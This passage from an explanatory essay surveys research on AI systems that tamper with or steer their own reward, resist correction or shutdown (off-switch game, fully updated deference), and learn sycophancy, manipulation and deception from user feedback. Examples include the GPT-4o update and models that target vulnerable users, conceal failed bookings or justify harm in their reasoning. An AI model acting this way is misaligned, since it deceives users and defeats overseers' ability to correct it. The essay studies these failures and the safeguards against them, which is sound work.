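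A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every goal it could learn. In the family where the parents are certain to disagree, suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up valuing. Asking her is then worth 9 instead of 10 by the banker's goal, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's goal. Asking the father is better by both goals. The child still asks the mother, because that earns 9 under the goal she supplies, while asking the father earns only 1 under the goal he supplies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way, and that any riggable process can be made to produce such a sacrifice by systematically relabelling the reward functions it teaches.

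### Asking what the feedback would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward they *would have* written had they never switched it on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery carries no information about what they would have written.

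To apply this generally, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right reward in each environment as the one that the original process would have taught an agent following $\pi_0$:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

They tested this in a small gridworld version of the career example. The agent starts with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker's goal, collecting the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps giving the two goals equal weight. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learned.

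| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own objective | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

When both parents are certain to say doctor, the standard agent takes the money without asking either of them. Asking would lower its expected reward, so it avoids hearing an answer it can already predict. When the mother is certain to say banker, the standard agent walks to her and back before taking the money, because it fully adopts the banker's goal only after she actually answers. The counterfactual agent can predict her answer and goes straight for the money.

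The experiment shows these failures clearly, but its scores for both agents are based on the counterfactual agent's standard. If the father were the better judge, with independent answers the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The method still requires a hard decision, which is now the choice of default policy.

A counterfactual agent can also ignore corrections prompted by the optimiser's own actions, which matter a great deal for an adaptive objective. In the effort example, the analyst found the error in her rising line only because the optimiser had moved $m$ up to 5. If it had stayed at $m=2$, she would have kept the old line. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to stay at $m=2$ would therefore ignore her correction and keep following the old line to $m=10$. A default policy of moving to 5 and stopping would fix this, but choosing it requires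 knowing roughly where the line becomes wrong.

Adaptive objectives are learning processes that people can modify while they run, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that such a process "will almost certainly be riggable". To make one uninfluenceable, its designers have to settle most questions in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", which is what adapting was meant to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to modify, but they don't provide one.

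### Judging plans by the current reward

Another approach leaves the learning process alone and changes how the agent evaluates its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies *reward tampering*, meaning inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, which ordinary reward hacking leaves untouched.

In one gridworld, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

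Let $\theta_t$ be the reward settings at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world. The standard agent maximises $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_t)$, so it gains by changing later settings. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that at time $k$ maximise $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_k)$ instead, so they evaluate the whole future with their current settings. Such an agent has no incentive to make its future reward more generous.

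The agent's next move depends on whether it anticipates changes to its settings. If it does, it can foresee that a corrected version of itself would gather diamonds, which are bad by its current settings, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present settings will govern all its future actions, it doesn't touch the tiles or avoid the user. It passes the user on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance", because the agent acts as if the change were certain not to happen.

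An agent that ignores coming changes would satisfy an assumption behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that regular revisions keep helping, namely that the optimiser doesn't hinder them. It pays for this in other ways:

- It doesn't prepare for a revision, so it may fill the goal area with rocks that it later has to clear out. An agent that expected its goal to change would have a reason to avoid steps that are hard to undo.
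- It doesn't protect its reward settings from accidents.
- It has no reason to seek a correction, so a user who stands off its route may never get to make one.

The guarantee also assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can see the settings, the agent might gain by changing them, for example to convince those parties that it will cooperate.

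Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that do plan for updates but can't gain by steering them. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call this condition unriggable. Everitt and colleagues' designs include the counterfactual agent and an agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed true reward. In the gridworld, the second agent goes to the user as soon as possible. They suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process. People can then replace that process if the learning goes wrong, without the agent resisting.

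None of this protects the information that the reward function receives. In another gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of on what the camera shows, because the agent needs accurate beliefs for planning. That works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and the paper leaves open how to train it to do so.

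### When the goal ought to change

Everitt and colleagues assume that the user has one fixed task in mind. But people change their minds, and a system that talks to them every day may be part of the reason. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should maximise when it can influence how a person's preferences change.

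In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories. When a system first shows him some, he rates them at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist and he rates each later showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a positive total by the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple model with two possible sets of preferences, in which an irreversible change leads from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to cause it.

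Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences solves this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the rule keeps him one and pulls him back if he loses interest. Periodically refitting the reward model may not help, because someone whose preferences the system has locked in may confirm them each time.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although each step then has a reward of −10 under his new preferences.

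Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a drawback in each.

| Whose preferences count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays within one step |
| The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
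| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still produce influence |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's at the present moment, with no planning beyond it | Less capable, and still open to influence that pays at once |
| A single set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
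| All sets the person could come to have, none of which may be worse off than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The methods that protect Bob from manipulation can also prevent a therapy chatbot from helping its user. Suppose a user called Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises his initial preferences would encourage those patterns. Counterfactual learning has a similar limitation if the default policy is never to talk to him, because it would then disregard any change in his preferences that the therapy caused.

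Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story attached to the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, so structure alone doesn't distinguish the cases. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with a subject that Bob finds tedious until he understands it, the same numbers could describe an education. The difference depends on what people consider a legitimate way to change someone's mind, and the ratings don't record that.

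These toy examples use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail in a real product. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled the philosophical question. That seems reasonable, but designers still decide which changes count as improvements, whether or not they realise it.

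### Assistance games

The most developed alternative gives the agent no adjustable objective of its own. It is called an *assistance game*, though *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced it under the name in its title. The agent and a person share a single payoff, which depends on a fixed parameter $\theta$ that only the person can observe. The agent tries to maximise this payoff while learning about $\theta$ from what the person does. Stuart Russell and other computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the framework, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) is a recent contribution to it.

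The case for this design is strong. A child who adopts whatever career goal a parent names can gain by choosing which parent to ask. That incentive disappears if the child treats the answer as evidence about which career is better, because bribing the mother to say "banker" would spoil the evidence without making banking a better career. Everitt and colleagues show formally that, under their assumptions, an agent that treats feedback this way has only one reason to influence it, which is to make it more informative. The agent also has a reason to ask questions and welcome correction, so nobody has to program these habits separately.

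Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked this out for the most drastic form of correction. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person allows the action exactly when it helps, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

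$$\Delta=\min\{\,\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

The gain from waiting can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. As an invented example, suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it would be harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even though its objective places no value on obedience itself.

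That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, and suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability $q$. Waiting is then worth $10(p-q)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$, so the robot should defer only if $q<1-p$, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be bad. With $q=0.05$, it defers at $p=0.6$ but not at $p=0.99$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err less when more is at stake, and find the same kind of trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

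Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't simply make it very unsure of itself. They also find that excess uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown needlessly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption of shared information and constructs cases where, counterintuitively, the agent defers less as the person becomes better informed.

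When several people give feedback, they may misrepresent their preferences to pull the agent towards their own interests. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and explore how far the losses from choosing badly deter people from doing it.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain, and learning reduces that uncertainty. With a person who errs 5% of the time, it stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure that its action is good. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that has learned everything it can from people's behaviour will act on its conclusions and treat further protests as uninformative.

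An agent may prefer to avoid shutdown even before it has finished learning its goal, because it expects to learn more and then pursue the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

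Defenders of assistance games can reply that an agent that has learned what people want has no need to defer. That is true as far as it goes, but the critics want deference as a safeguard in case the agent has learned the wrong thing. Uncertainty doesn't provide that safeguard if the agent is confident and wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. More data could teach the AI the colour, but no amount of data would teach it that people don't want paperclips if its model never allowed for that possibility.

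*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of an error that produces this result. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine calculates the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. The faulty machine chooses the risky action whatever the person says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than gains in the other cases can offset.

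Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because shutting down scores worse than continuing in the machine's faulty calculation. Hard-wiring the machine to obey the instruction does help. The person can then always recommend the safe action and shut down any machine that disregards the advice, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the instruction works if it can. Carey also tries giving the machine, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the machine, but fails if avoiding it is slightly better.

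A designer could widen the machine's beliefs to allow for a mistake as crude as a sign error. But Carey argues that nobody can compute with a set of beliefs that covers every possible mistake, so some will always lie outside it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article from the same debate, argues that the agent would need to allow that its formula for learning from people may be wrong. The agent couldn't treat this as one more uncertainty to average over, and nobody has yet written down what it should do instead.

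Researchers disagree even about how an agent should treat requests to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports a definition under which an agent should neither prevent nor cause such a request. The paper drops the ban on causing one, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it.

Assistance games also have the same limitation as the work on reward tampering, which is that $\theta$ never changes. If Charlie's goals improve during therapy, an agent built on this model has to interpret his old and new statements as evidence about the same unchanging goals. It could average the statements or treat one set as a mistake, but it cannot represent the possibility that both were accurate when he made them.

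### Steering without a plan

The agents described so far in this section steer their objectives because they calculate that doing so is to their advantage. Training can produce the same behaviour in a system that makes no such calculation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting these opportunities may not require advanced causal reasoning, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension.

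Suppose a company tries out two versions of an assistant for a month, and neither plans beyond the answer it is writing. Version A's answers deserve 7 out of 10, and its users rate them 7 throughout. Version B's answers deserve 6, but its flattery gradually makes users less critical, and by the end of the month they rate its answers 8. If the company keeps the version with the higher final rating, it keeps B. After many such choices, it could have a system that is very good at changing its users, although no part of it ever predicted how they would change.

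Ordinary RLHF can select for influence on raters within a single answer. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so anything in it that wins them over raises its score. Carroll and colleagues liken this to maximising a person's final preferences, and suggest that it may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them.

The distinction matters because a remedy for planning may not affect selection. An agent that judges plans by its current reward has no reason to make its raters more lenient, but a company that compares final ratings will still prefer B. Shortening the horizon has a similar weakness. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system trained one step at a time can't learn a manipulation that takes many steps, but it can learn one that works immediately. They give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now and erodes users'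 trust later. A longer horizon would help there, because the loss of trust would then lower the system's reward. They also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is optimising only for the short term, and the company's monthly comparison shows one way to misjudge this.

The choice of training algorithm may also matter. Everitt and colleagues expect some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, to account for future changes to the reward. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action next, may naturally ignore those changes. Two systems with the same written objective could therefore differ in whether they resist correction.

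Ratings from people whom neither version had influenced would have favoured A, whether B's flattery came from planning or from selection. Such ratings are probably the most practical protection for a team that can't see inside its optimiser. But outside raters don't know each user's circumstances, and they would apply the old standard even when a user had good reason to abandon it. A panel that shared Charlie's original outlook would mark the chatbot down for helping him.

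## Learning from the reactions of live users

Users know their own circumstances better than an outside panel does, and they react to a deployed system without being asked. They click, press a thumbs-up button, leave mid-conversation or come back the next day. A developer who revises the objective from these reactions gets feedback on the current version from its users at almost no cost, whereas iterated RLHF needs a new batch of paid comparisons.

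A thumbs-up records approval at the moment of reading and a return visit records use, but neither shows whether the answer helped the person. Someone who gets confident but wrong tax advice may approve of it months before the penalty arrives. More use can even go with worse outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to treat usage as a measure of benefit.

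### A heart button as the reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted continued use. Ten percentage points more hearts on a user's first day were associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

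One reward model was trained on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that users liked but didn't heart. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals a heart.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions directly on the heart score, so the test didn't cover how a chatbot behaves when it is optimised for that score.

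Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion parameters, using weights of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score and varying only the weight on hearts. They randomly assigned live users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
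| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The estimate of the smaller gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" had therefore received hearts twice as often as the average message, and the policy learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

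The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If goodbyes kept their two-to-one advantage, the extra ones would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think that optimisation mainly made the tone more cheerful, and the heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A change in tone is harder to judge than a repeated goodbye, because a warmer reply may comfort a lonely person or merely flatter them, and either could earn a heart.

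### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI published the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, is more specific. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened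 its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how such changes could still reward flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.30 points under the old reward, and each of three changes raises its score by 0.12. With one change, flattery still loses 0.18 points, and with two it loses 0.06. With all three it gains 0.06, and training starts to reinforce it.

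The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI. Neither account identifies the primary signal, gives the signals' weights or reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal contributed. The first account describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, while the second calls them an additional signal in this update. These descriptions could still both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

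OpenAI was more open about the tests in its second account. Its offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its *A/B tests*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

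Those A/B tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because their measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of reaction that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that wins approval by flattery should do well in both the training and the tests. OpenAI had no outcome measure for this fault that was independent of user approval.

Users quickly noticed the chatbot's absurd praise and complained about it in public over the weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a "soggy cereal cafe", which the chatbot said had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

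The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article supports the outline of the company's story but adds some less flattering details. The update, which employees knew as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees said that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's second account says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The discussion may have taken place outside the formal tests, but the article and OpenAI's account give very different impressions of what the company knew.

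OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, which employees called GG, but that version was sycophantic too. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

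### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches. According to one expert in Fortune (2025), targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

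Later models seem better. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds. A study by the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to encourage delusional thinking and dependence. These findings don't show how OpenAI now uses thumbs ratings, so the improvement can't be credited to a particular change in the reward.

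Users' reactions can also affect the objective through managers' decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and withdrew it on 13 February 2026. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Even if a company removes an approval signal from training, it can still select for approval when it decides which model to release.

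Hill and Valentino-DeVries count nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was the default for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about the thumbs signal in particular. But they suggest that the worst harm falls on a small minority of users, so an average over all users may hide it.

### Training on users who are easy to please

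Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that minority in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest model, labelled the best-rated thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, and trained the model on both. They built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

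| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users tempted by drugs, violence or theft talk to a therapy chatbot | Encourage them |
| A booking tool fails without the user seeing it | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is undecided about something harmful, such as starting to smoke | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

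The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, so exploiting them predictably earned high ratings. It is more worrying that the model learned to do this so easily. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, even though the training explored only by random sampling.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else suitable advice. It identified them from hints in their background descriptions, such as signs of dependence on the therapist. The result didn't depend on the exact hints and held even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

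Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, giving everyone encouragement earns 2%, and giving each group what it likes earns 100%. Training for approval therefore favours tailoring the response to the group, and an A/B test against good advice for everyone would show an improvement of two percentage points.

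Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in the therapy setting. The examples improved the model's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. These tests were poor at detecting harmful behaviour in any case. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

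The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions tried was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect. Dynalize may have had the same problem with counselling replies, where a penalised habit seemed to return in new forms.

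Monitoring the model's written reasoning might not help much either. When asked to reason before replying, a trained model almost always justified the harmful answer as being for the user's own good.

The same thing happened with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it is unclear how far the result applies to real people. Every user was simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with the undecided user is unrealistic. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at misleading human annotators about whether answers were correct. The models had no information about those annotators, whereas a deployed chatbot can gather a lot about each user.

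The live experiment at Meta is the closest follow-up with real users, but it could have missed a policy that targeted vulnerable users, because Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the users were. The share of vulnerable users may also be much smaller than 2%. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting effect weakened as the share of exploitable users fell, but it is unknown whether the effect persists at 0.07%.

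### Learners that change who their users are

A system can also raise its average rating by losing the people who rate it badly. Suppose a news service has 1,000 readers and predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half of them and 50% for the other half, for an average of 70%. If half of the less predictable readers leave, the average rises to about 77%, although the predictions for the remaining readers have not improved.

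In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that change the distribution of their own data. Retraining in performative prediction can also cause this shift, but Krueger and colleagues ask when a learner will *exploit* it. Their main finding is that whether a learner does so can depend on the training procedure, even when the objective stays the same.

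In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the training chose which agents to copy.

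Even without selection, Q-learning set to value only immediate reward kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current move with points that the previous move had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose only task was to predict clicks. In the simulation, showing people a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations affect readers in these ways, it shows that selection can amplify such effects, but not how large they are on a real site.

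Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners among several copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Choosing HH partly for how often users returned to it was also selection among learners, but a single short A/B test gives a candidate little time to change its users or drive them away.

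### Facebook and the angry face

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did. Starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking system counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus described what followed in the *Washington Post* in 2021, drawing on leaked company documents. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people were seeing less misinformation and less disturbing material, and that their activity on the site hadn't changed.

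Facebook's revision of the target seems to have narrowed the gap between the proxy and the real outcome with little downside, although it took three years and the evidence comes from the company itself. The reactions alone couldn't have prompted the change, because the old formula counted an angry reaction as a success. Facebook also had to measure what the posts contained.

### Comparing the safeguards

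| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys weeks or months later | Answers that pleased people but turned out badly | People who have left, or whose standards the system has changed |
| A group of users kept on an old version | Slow changes in the users themselves | Faults that the old version shares |
| A cap on the weight of live signals | Extreme optimisation of one reaction | Harm that appears even at a low weight |
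| Release tests that can block an update | Known faults, before most users meet them | Faults that nobody thought to test for |

The cap has the most direct evidence from live use. At Meta, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated goodbyes and recovered three quarters of the lost helpfulness, but lost about two thirds of the gain in hearts. Even at 0.1, "bye" appeared almost three times as often as in the baseline. A cap also has to cover everything that rewards approval, because several small changes can add up, as OpenAI thinks they did in April 2025. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness. That should stop pointless goodbyes, but it wouldn't stop flattery that also scores well on helpfulness.

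Delayed surveys come closer to measuring benefit. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily but did not explain how it would measure it. Such a measure is difficult to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to model than hearts. Surveys are probably more useful for measuring outcomes than as a reward, provided they include people who have stopped using the service.

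Keeping some users on an old version for months is the best way to detect gradual influence, as long as the team compares the groups on something other than approval. Detecting rare harms requires large groups. If an update raised the share of users in crisis from 0.07% to 0.10%, a team would need about 148,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A service with hundreds of millions of users can easily form groups that large, but a small company can't.

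Of these safeguards, only release tests can stop a known fault before an update reaches the public, and they work only if someone is willing to act on them. In April 2025, OpenAI's own testers warned about an update, but the company released it because its metrics looked good. The choice of test cases matters too. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those in training, because general benchmarks may never include the cues that trigger targeted behaviour.

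A release test also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a company blocks any update that increases flattery by more than 5% over the previous version, and each update increases it by 3%. Every update passes, but after ten of them the model flatters users 34% more than it did at the start.

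## Adaptive management: updating harvest rules from monitoring

A company with millions of users can see their reactions within hours, but the managers who set duck hunting limits in North America have to wait until survey crews count the ducks the following spring. By then, drought or rain has also affected the population, so managers have to set limits every year without knowing exactly how much hunting matters.

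*Adaptive management* means making such decisions while learning from their results. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They argued that nobody can predict an ecosystem well enough to fix a policy in advance, so managers should expect surprises and choose policies they can correct. Carl Walters worked out much of the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), which treats a harvest limit as partly an experiment. In 2007 the US Interior Department published a technical guide for its agencies by Byron Williams, Robert Szaro and Carl Shapiro. One of those agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service, had regulated duck hunting this way since 1995.

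### The yearly cycle

The technical guide separates a set-up phase from the cycle itself. During set-up, managers and interested groups agree on an objective, a list of possible actions, some rival models of how the population responds, and a plan for monitoring it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management*, an overview of the duck programme, describes what then happens each year:

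1. Managers choose the action that best serves the objective, given the state of the population and their confidence in each model.
2. Each model predicts the next breeding population.
3. Survey crews count the birds.
4. Managers raise the weights of the models that predicted the count well, lower the others, and start again.

A model's *weight* is the probability that it is the best description of the population. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and predicts $\mu_i$ birds, and crews count $x$, its new weight is

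$$w_i'=\frac{w_iL_i}{\sum_j w_jL_j},\qquad L_i=e^{-(x-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

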